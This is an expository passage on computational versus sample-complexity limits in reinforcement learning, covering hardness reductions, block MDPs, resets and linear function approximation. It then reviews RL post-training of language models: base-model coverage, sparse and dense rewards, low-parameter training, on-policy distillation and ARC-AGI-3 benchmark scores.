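Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, show that for one kind of structure there is probably no fast alternative to the slow search. In this structure, transitions are deterministic, there are two or three actions, and both Q* and V* are linear in d known features. Bilinear classes cover this case, so a polynomial number of samples is enough. Yet no algorithm finds a good policy in time polynomial in d, even with a simulator, unless NP = RP. Few computer scientists believe that NP = RP, which would mean that randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

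The proof turns a puzzle of this kind, called 3-SAT, into an environment. The puzzle has v variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". A solution is a choice of values for the variables that satisfies every clause. The proof uses puzzles with at most one solution, which are still hard.

Each state consists of an assignment of true or false to all v variables and the number of steps taken so far. The episode starts with every variable false. Each of the three actions flips a different variable in the first clause that the current assignment violates. The solution satisfies that clause, so it differs from the current assignment in at least one of the three variables. Some action therefore brings the learner one variable closer to the solution, and a learner that knew the solution would reach it in at most v steps.

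The episode ends at the solution or after H = v³ steps. It then pays 1 with probability

(1 − (ℓ + m) / (H + v))³,

where ℓ is the number of steps taken and m the number of variables that still differ from the solution. With 100 variables, reaching the solution directly pays almost every time. An episode that runs out of steps pays at most once in a trillion.

This reward makes the optimal values linear in features of the state. A correct flip raises ℓ by one and lowers m by one, so their sum does not change, and the formula above gives V* in every state. The distance m is a linear function of the solution's variables, so its cube is a sum of products of up to three of them, each multiplied by a number that depends only on the current state. These numbers can serve as the features and the products as the weights. With 100 variables, there are about 167,000 such products.

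A learner with unlimited computing power would need very few episodes. It could list the clauses it has discovered, find an assignment that satisfies all of them, and move toward that assignment. Whenever the environment offers flips from a listed clause, one of them brings the learner closer. If the flips come from a new clause, the learner can identify it with three simulator queries. Every episode therefore ends at the solution or adds a clause to the list, so with 400 clauses the learner needs at most 401 episodes. But finding an assignment that satisfies a list of clauses is the original puzzle. Trying all 2^100 assignments at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

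Kane and colleagues finish the proof by showing that a fast learner could be used to solve the puzzle quickly. A program can simulate the environment from the clauses alone, except for the tiny reward for running out of steps. It cannot compute that reward, which depends on the distance to the unknown solution, so it always gives zero reward there. A fast learner plays too few episodes to detect the difference. (For learners whose running time is a higher power of d, the proof raises the exponent in the reward.) The learner must therefore still return a good policy, and any good policy leads to the solution.

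Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, strengthened the result to a lower bound on running time that is exponential in the number of features and the horizon. The proof requires the stronger assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, even for randomized algorithms.

Requiring linear value functions for more policies sometimes removes this difficulty. If every policy's Q-function is linear, a learner with a simulator can find a good policy in polynomial time. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, study an intermediate case, where the Q-functions are linear for a particular class of policies. Each policy in the class scores the actions with a linear formula and takes the one with the highest score. Finding a policy whose value is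 within 0.05 of the best in the class is NP-hard, even with a simulator.

These are worst-case results too. Existing programs solve many 3-SAT puzzles with far more than 100 variables, and the proofs do not show that the environments engineers care about contain the hard puzzles.

### Exploring without labels

Training a neural network is also intractable in the worst case, yet it often works in practice. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, therefore ask whether learning to act is easy when prediction is easy.

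Golowich and colleagues study block MDPs, where a few hidden states produce many images. In the corresponding prediction problem, a program receives images with noisy labels whose average depends only on the hidden state, and has to predict the average label for new images. Both problems need only a modest amount of data. Earlier work showed that learning to act takes at least as much computation as prediction. Golowich and colleagues prove, under an assumption from cryptography, that exploring can take more computation than prediction.

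The assumption concerns another puzzle, learning parities with noise. The task is to find a secret string of n bits from a set of clues. Each clue consists of a random n-bit string and its parity, a bit that records whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd or even. If the parities are always right, slightly more than n clues are usually enough to find the secret by solving a system of linear equations. If each parity is wrong with probability ½ − δ for a small δ, nobody knows a fast method. The assumption is that the time needed grows faster than any power of 1/δ.

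A simplified version of their environment has two hidden states, 0 and 1, and two steps. The first state is random. One action keeps the state and the other switches it. Each image contains a clue about the same secret, and the clue's parity bit is flipped once more if the hidden state is 1. The image also contains an encrypted copy of the state, which anyone who knows the secret can read.

Take δ = 0.01, so that a clue is right 51 percent of the time once the extra flip is undone.

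- In the prediction problem, the label shows the hidden state. If it is accurate, the program can undo the extra flip and has clues that are right 51 percent of the time.
- An exploring learner has no labels, only two images from the same episode. It knows whether it switched the state, so it can add the two clues together, bit by bit, and the hidden state cancels out. But the errors combine. The new clue is right only 50.02 percent of the time.

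In general, the advantage over guessing falls from δ to 2δ². More clues would make up for this statistically, but by assumption the computing time rises by more than any fixed power of 1/δ.

The learner must also solve the puzzle. To reach state 0 in every episode, it must switch when the state is 1 and stay when the state is 0. The actions of a policy that does this show which hidden state each image came from, so they could serve as the missing labels, and labels make the secret easier to find.

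With only two steps, acting at random reaches each state half the time, which usually counts as adequate exploration. The full proof therefore uses longer episodes and, for any chosen power, constructs a family of block MDPs where exploration takes longer than prediction by more than that power of the problem's size. This separation applies to exploration without a reward. Golowich and colleagues show that an oracle for the prediction problem may not help when there is a reward to maximize. In their construction, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of hidden states, so the learner has no informative labels to give the oracle.

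They also list cases where prediction is enough. In one, episodes last a single step, so random actions explore well enough. In another, a data set already covers the environment. In a third, transitions are deterministic, so the learner can explore with fixed sequences of actions and compare the images they lead to.

### Going back to an earlier state

*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) shows that, under a mild condition, an efficient method for exploration in block MDPs gives an efficient method for a particular prediction problem, and vice versa. In that problem, the program receives two images at a time and predicts a label that depends on both hidden states, such as whether the second image followed the first or came from a different episode.

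If the learner can return to states it has already visited, predicting from one image at a time is enough. It returns to a particular image many times, takes the same action each time, and collects the images that follow. It does the same with other images and actions. It can then label each collected image by whether it followed the first image and action, which gives it the labels it lacked without resets. Resets therefore reduce the computation exploration requires, or at least allow a simpler oracle.

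They can also relax what the learner has to know. GOLF needs a complete list of value functions because it compares each prediction with the reward plus the predicted value of a random next state. Even the correct candidate misses this target by chance, and squaring the errors makes the misses look like mistakes. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, remove most of this noise by returning to the state, repeating the action many times and averaging the results. Their algorithm, SimGolf, only needs a list that contains Q*. If C is the coverability and N the number of candidates, it needs on the order of

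H⁵C² log(N/δ) / ε⁴

samples, up to logarithmic factors.

This settles the case of the robot with a film playing behind it, for which a complete list was hard to build. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the decoder class, the researchers' formula for such environments gives about 500 million samples for three places, two actions, three steps and ε = 0.1, however many frames the film has. They conjecture that low coverability and a list containing Q* would not be enough without resets.

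SimGolf still searches all the surviving candidates, so it saves samples but not computing time. The same paper's second algorithm, RVFS, avoids this search. It keeps a small set of states and actions from which it tests its value estimates. When a test fails at a later step, RVFS adds the state and action where it failed to the set and refits the estimates from there. If the class of value functions is convex, this takes only convex optimization, which cannot get stuck at a poor solution. However, RVFS needs a stronger form of coverability. It also needs either a constant gap between the best action and the rest or a class that contains the value functions of all policies.

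Go-Explore, which resets to states it reached earlier, greatly outperformed programs without resets on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires systematic exploration. Simulators can usually be reset, but doctors cannot return a patient to an earlier state.

### An efficient algorithm without resets

Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo's algorithm for linear Bellman completeness with deterministic transitions is efficient in both samples and computation, and it needs no resets. The starting state and the rewards may be random. An earlier algorithm for random transitions took time exponential in the number of actions, and one for deterministic transitions needed an oracle that searches over all states and actions. The new algorithm only has to find the best action in a given state, which it can do by trying each one.

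It first ignores the real rewards and finds out which directions in feature space the learner can reach. At each step of the episode:

1. It picks a direction it has not yet covered and invents a reward equal to the feature vector's component in that direction.
2. It plans a policy that maximizes this reward, and another that minimizes it.
3. It runs both. If either often produces features outside the directions covered so far, it adds a new direction and keeps the policy.

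The algorithm can add at most d directions. The invented rewards and the transitions contain no noise, so least squares recovers the values exactly for nearly all starting states, which prevents errors from multiplying from step to step. The algorithm then estimates the real rewards by ordinary regression on data that cover the reachable directions, and plans as though the estimates were exact.

"Efficient" here means polynomial, which can still be impractical. For 20 features, ten steps and a tolerance of 0.1, the paper's settings require more than 10^17 episodes for a single run of step 3. These settings come from a proof, so the algorithm may work with far fewer episodes.

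### Which cost falls

| Structure | Episodes or samples | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Linear Bellman completeness, deterministic transitions | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Linear Bellman completeness, random transitions | Polynomial | Polynomial for a fixed number of actions, otherwise unknown |
| Every policy's Q-function linear, deterministic transitions | Polynomial | Polynomial |
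| Every policy's Q-function linear, random transitions | Polynomial | Polynomial with resets, unknown without |
| Q* and V* linear, deterministic transitions | Polynomial | Not polynomial unless NP = RP |
| Block MDP | Polynomial | Polynomial with an oracle for pairs of images |

The claim that structure makes learning easy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether "easy" means fewer trials or less computation. Every row of the table supports the conclusion of the argument against worst-case bounds, that a learner which exploits the rules of its environment needs far fewer trials. But the 3-SAT environment shows that exploiting the rules can be computationally intractable. A small change in the assumptions can also make computation hard even though the learner still needs few trials. Kosoy and Pathak study slot-machine problems where each hypothesis describes the environment only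 partly and an adversary decides the rest. They give a polynomial-time learner with regret of order √K for one linear version, and prove that several slight generalizations are NP-hard.

Whether it matters more to reduce trials or computation depends on where the trials take place. In a clinic, a month of computing is worthwhile if it spares a hundred patients a poor treatment. In a simulated game, each trial is itself a computation, so an algorithm that needs a million fewer episodes but searches for a year may not reduce the total computation.

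## Language models: prior knowledge as structure

Writing text is a reinforcement learning problem with very simple dynamics. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Transitions are deterministic and known, and the learner can go back to any earlier state by keeping only the first part of a text. The problem is difficult because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 answers of a thousand tokens. If the learner is rewarded only at the end, for a correct answer, the problem is the tree lock with 100,000 branches at every point.

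Yet this kind of training works, because the learner starts from a base model, a pre-trained language model that already gives some good answers a reasonable probability. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) used a 14-word film quote about a box of chocolates as a target. Picking tokens uniformly at random would produce the quote at most once in 10^70 attempts, while the base model Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5 percent of attempts.

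How much a success rate of 3.5 percent helps depends on the number of attempts. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if every answer fails, none is above average, and the model gets no gradient. A group of 16 answers contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^16, where p is the success rate. That is 43 percent for p = 3.5 percent and 8 percent for p = 0.5 percent. For p = one in a million, the model gets a gradient from only one group in 62,500. Each success also makes later ones more likely, so a small difference in the starting rate can determine whether the model learns the task.

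### Few grades, many samples

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this dependence on the base model into a theorem. Their learner maximizes the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the base model (the KL divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities). The best policy π* multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The coverage coefficient is

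C_cov = max over prompts x and answers y of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x).

Coverability, from an earlier section, concerns all policies at once, whereas C_cov compares one base model with one target policy.

Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1, a wrong one receives 0, and β = 0.1. If the base model is right 0.5 percent of the time, the best policy is right 99 percent of the time and C_cov is 198, about the number of answers one would have to sample from the base model to find a correct one. If the base model is right once in a million attempts, even the best policy is right only 2 percent of the time, because the penalty for a larger change would exceed the added reward. C_cov is then about 21,600, close to its upper limit of e^(1/β) = 22,026.

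Foster and colleagues count the answers that someone has to grade separately from the answers that the learner samples from a model. If rewards are a linear function of d features, each grade also gives information about other answers. An existing algorithm then needs only on the order of d²/ε² grades, however poor the coverage is, but nobody knows how to run it in polynomial time.

The number of samples does depend on coverage. In the proof, one hidden answer earns a high reward, and the base model rarely produces it. The learner may also sample from adjusted versions of the base model, each of which favours some direction in feature space. An adjusted version is likely to produce the hidden answer only if its direction is nearly right, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. Otherwise, the learner has to draw about C_cov answers from the base model. Unless it grades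 at least an eighth of all possible answers, it therefore needs a number of samples on the order of

min( C_cov, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) )

when the highest reward is 1. The proof assumes that the learner finds answers only by sampling. A textbook solution or a hint would be a way around the bound.

### SpannerSampling

The paper's own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few grades and comes close to the lower bound on samples. It has two phases.

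1. It draws many pairs of answers from the base model and computes the difference between the two answers' features. If earlier pairs already cover that direction well, it discards the pair without asking for a grade. Otherwise, it has both answers graded and adds the pair to a small collection, the spanner.
2. It fits a linear reward model to all the grades so far. It then draws one answer directly from the base model and a second by rejection sampling, which means drawing answers repeatedly and accepting each with a probability proportional to e^(predicted reward/β). It has both graded, adds them to the data and repeats.

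In the second phase, the algorithm treats the predicted reward as zero wherever the spanner covers the features poorly. Otherwise, a wrong prediction in an unfamiliar direction could make the algorithm search for answers the base model almost never gives. With this rule, about C_cov draws are usually enough to find an acceptable answer.

With 20 features, β = ε = 0.1 and C_cov = 198, the formulas give about 40,000 grades and about 30 trillion samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A base model with a tenth of that coverage coefficient would need a tenth of the samples but just as many grades. These numbers are far too large to be practical, and even after training, the final policy has to draw about C_cov samples for every answer.

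Foster and colleagues prove that a simpler approach, changing the training objective so that the model itself produces more varied answers, cannot work efficiently in all the cases their theory covers. Under an assumption similar to the one behind the exponential hardness of 3-SAT, a learner that explores only with adjusted models of the linear kind described above cannot keep both the number of grades and the amount of computation low.

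In practice, the simpler method can still help. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's internal activations as features and gives an answer a larger bonus the more its features differ from those of other answers, much like the bonus in LSVI-UCB. After training with this bonus added to the reward, a model with 7 billion parameters solved as many problems from a 2024 mathematics contest in 80 attempts as the same model trained with ordinary GRPO solved in 256. The paper also uses the bonus without any training, to choose which answers from a large pool to check, which reduces the number of answers that need grading but not the number the model must generate.

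### Likely steps, unlikely answers

Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, and the base model gives each correct token a probability of ½ if all the earlier ones are correct. The model then produces the whole answer about once in a billion attempts. But a policy that always picks the correct token only has to double each correct token's probability. Foster and colleagues define token-level coverage as the largest factor by which the policy raises any token's probability. For an answer of H tokens, it can be 2 or less even when C_cov is 2^H or more.

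Their second algorithm explores one token at a time, and the number of samples it needs is polynomial in this smaller coefficient. It works backwards from the last token, and for each position it keeps a collection of informative partial answers to return to. The size of the vocabulary does not matter, and an action can also be a longer piece of text, such as a step in a proof. Foster and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept because its other polynomial factors are much worse than those of SpannerSampling.

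The result also needs the stronger assumption that the best policy adjusts the base model's probabilities at every token through a linear function of known features, which linear rewards do not guarantee. Without this assumption, good token-level coverage is not enough. For example, uniform random play on a two-action tree lock has a token-level coverage of 2, yet opening the lock takes exponentially many trials because nothing links the value of one partial code to that of another.

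Accurate scores for partial answers can provide that link. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, analyse a method that extends many partial answers in parallel, copies those with high scores and drops those with low ones. They prove that the computation grows only polynomially with the number of steps H if the error in the scores from one step to the next is at most of order 1/H. Such errors can multiply, and over a hundred steps a factor of 1.01 per step grows to 2.7, while a factor of 1.1 grows to nearly 14,000.

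### Changing the odds before training

Clay and colleagues tested the role of coverage by changing it. They fine-tuned one copy of each base model to make it more likely to produce the film quote, using data in which a fifth of the examples were the quote, and trained another copy to avoid it. Then they applied reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, given only if a model's text contained the exact quote. The table shows how often each model produced the quote in 10,000 attempts, before and after this training.

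| Model | Chance raised first | Unmodified | Chance lowered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

The copies of each model differ only in their preliminary training, so this is good evidence that coverage itself matters. Size did not make up for missing coverage, as the unmodified copy of the largest model never produced the quote and learned nothing. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 training steps, then improved rapidly.

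The outcome depends on more than the starting rate. In a second test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given a 2025 mathematics contest problem that asked for the number of integer pairs that solve an equation. It was right in 3.9 percent of 128 attempts, slightly more often than Qwen2-7B had produced the quote. After training with a sparse reward, it was right in only 10 percent. This is possibly because correct solutions can be worded very differently, while the quote is always the same string, so one success may do less to make the next more likely. The experiment does not test this explanation.

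The researchers then tried dense rewards. For the quote, the reward rose as the text came closer, letter by letter, to the target, and Qwen3-1.7B reached 49 percent instead of 10. For the equation, another language model checked each attempt for five milestones in the solution and gave more credit for later ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then reached 92 percent.

Clay and colleagues' results support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw, which is that a good dense reward can teach behaviour the base model has almost no chance of showing. Every improvement started from a rate of at least 0.3 percent, and measured rates of zero stayed at zero with either reward, although the model trained to avoid the correct answer to the equation did learn to reach many of the milestones. Designing the milestone reward also required knowing how to solve the problem. Both tests used the same target for training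 and evaluation, so they don't show whether the skill carries over to other problems.

### Answers the base model almost never gives

A higher success rate after training may only mean that a model has become more reliable at something it could already do. To check, researchers give the base model many attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school math problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

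*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with their base models on physics and mathematics problems. When the limit on answer length was tight, most of the change in score came from whether a model finished its answer within it. When the limit was long enough, the trained models improved mainly on problems the base models could already solve sometimes. Problems that a base model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to any score, after subtracting the reverse cases. The base models had all learned to reason at length before the outcome RL, so there may have been less left to discover.

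*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a related argument that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what it could already do. The argument rests on an analysis which found that training materially changes fewer than 3 percent of token positions, and that the token it promotes is always among the base model's top five. This evidence does not establish the conclusion, because five options at each of 30 positions allow about 10^21 combinations. A trained model can pick from the base model's top five every time and still produce an answer that the base model would practically never give.

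Several studies have found that training can reach such answers. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, and failed on one that the starting model solved. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the base model was practically unable to solve the hardest test problems even with 1,024 attempts, but the trained model solved them reliably within 16. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of programming problems on which models went from no successes to near-perfect accuracy after a long period with almost no reward.

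No finite number of failures proves that a base model cannot solve a problem. After 1,024 failures in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. In the *AuXSpec* experiment, the starting model's deficit was still shrinking, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256. Even so, going from almost no successes in a thousand attempts to reliable success within 16 is a large change, and it may determine whether a learner with a limited number of attempts can solve the problem.

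The two sets of findings are compatible if training improves the steps that different problems share. Suppose a hard problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90 percent, the model solves the hard problem in 12 percent of attempts, and the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 87 percent.

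*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives the long plateau and sudden jump from such a process. Even after the model has mastered the easy problems, training on them keeps improving skills that the hard problems also require, but the effect is invisible until the model starts to earn rewards on the hard problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* also relied on help of this kind, including a warm-up with dense rewards and a sequence of problems from easy to hard. Without easier problems or partial credit, the model learns nothing from a prompt on which every attempt fails.

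### At most one bit per attempt

Even a successful attempt provides little information. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's own answers contain no useful signal until somebody grades them. So, as with the combination lock, a success-or-failure reward provides at most one bit per attempt, and much less when success is rare. At a success rate of 3.5 percent, each attempt provides 0.22 bits on average, so 16 attempts provide about 3.5 bits. At 0.5 percent, 16 attempts provide only 0.7 bits.

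If so little information is enough, a small change to the model should be enough too. In February 2026, Morris and colleagues tested this with a method that freezes a model's 7.6 billion parameters and trains only a few new numbers. Fixed random matrices translate these numbers into small changes throughout the network. With reinforcement learning on 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91 percent on grade-school math problems, compared with 83 percent for supervised training on worked solutions. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95 percent and supervised training reached 84 percent.

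The size of the improvement is less clear, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76 percent in one place and 88 percent in another. Six harder sets of math problems give a more useful comparison. On these, the model averaged 40.3 percent before training, 50.1 percent with 13 trained numbers and 55.2 percent with all its parameters trained, so training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from training all the parameters.

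Those 13 numbers hold 208 bits, far too few to contain a method for solving math problems. The method must already have been in the base model, and training mostly selected it, just as 10 bits are enough to pick one game from a list of a thousand. But this may not hold for every model. In the paper, Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training.

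They attribute the poor result of supervised training to the amount of detail in a worked solution. This training doesn't separate the features of the text that matter for getting the answer right from those that don't, so the model has to learn the wording along with the reasoning, and thirteen numbers are too few to store both.

### A teacher for every token

A model with more room to change can benefit from more detailed feedback. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model scores each token by how much more or less likely the teacher would have been than the student to choose it. A thousand-token answer then gives a thousand signals instead of one. These signals show where the student went wrong, so they are useful even when the whole answer fails. Watching somebody open the tree lock had a similar advantage.

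However, information does not grow in proportion to the number of signals. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) had a teacher score only the first part of each of 64 answers by a small student model to one math problem. They varied that part from 128 to 7,168 tokens. Scoring more than the first 1,024 tokens improved the student's accuracy on other problems very little.

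The later tokens were useful too. When the researchers trained the student on a single block of 1,024 tokens, its disagreement with the teacher fell by about 92 percent on that block, wherever the block was in the answer. But disagreement also fell by 46 to 70 percent on the unsupervised blocks. The student could learn much the same thing from different tokens, so counting the scored tokens overstates how much there was to learn. This resembles the eluder dimension, which does not count a query whose answer earlier queries already determine.

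Yao and colleagues used the overlap to save computation. Their method cuts the answers in each training batch to a random length, usually a short one, so training still occasionally includes the later parts. It achieved slightly higher accuracy on math problems with about 45 percent of the usual computation per update, and remained competitive on programming problems with about 60 percent. They analyzed overlap in detail on only one problem, so extra tokens may stop helping at a different point elsewhere. The method also requires a good teacher, and the one in their math experiments had acquired its skill through reinforcement learning.

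### Games without instructions

In these experiments, the model knows what kind of answer it has to produce, whereas *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests whether a system can learn an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. It is a collection of small games on a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and gets no instructions or description of the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. There are about 10^4,900 possible screens, too many for tabular learning. The designers also checked that a million random actions did not solve any level after the first, so random exploration fails too.

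The score depends on how many actions a system needs, compared with people playing for the first time. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for a completed level:

level score = min( 1.15, (human actions / system's actions)² ).

The human figure is roughly the median among players who finished the level. A system that takes 40 actions where people take 20 scores 0.25. Each level's weight equals its number, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A system that stops after four of six levels can therefore score at most 10/21, or about 48 percent. Computation between actions does not affect the score, so the test measures something close to sample complexity.

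In March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. Later results depend strongly on which of ARC Prize's two test setups is used. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
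|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems at launch | March 2026 | under 1% | not reported separately |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scores for November come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The other two November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. That page does not list the setup for Claude Fable 5.2's score of 97.7 percent, but the score is too high to be the model's standard one.

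With the provider's setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. It now reports that leading systems usually finish a game about as efficiently as people do once they have worked out its rules.

These results show that a system can learn an unfamiliar game from very little interaction, but they do not show how much of this comes from prior knowledge and how much from better exploration. A system that already expects keys to move objects and walls to block them has fewer hypotheses to test. A system with weaker expectations might finish in the same number of moves by choosing more informative actions. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues more generally that comparing a system's efficiency with people's does not establish its underlying ability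 to adapt.

Comparing the two setups does not separate these explanations either, because the setups differ in what the same model remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing the history tripled an earlier model's score. A model may therefore seem to explore poorly partly because it forgets.

The designers tried to limit the role of prior knowledge by avoiding words, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games, and by keeping most of the games private. But the games still rely on expectations about objects, geometry and simple physics, which a model can learn from its training data. Training can also prepare a model for the format. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, possibly because developers generated large numbers of similar puzzles. As evidence,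 it cites a model that correctly used the tests' numbering of colours although the prompt had not mentioned it.

Researchers could measure the role of prior knowledge as Dubey and colleagues did for people, by changing the games so that similar objects no longer look or behave alike, while keeping the number of actions in the shortest solution the same. If a model then needed far more actions, its expectations about objects must have accounted for much of its efficiency in the original games. To measure the role of exploration, they could keep the model and its memory the same and change only how it chooses actions while the rules are still unknown.
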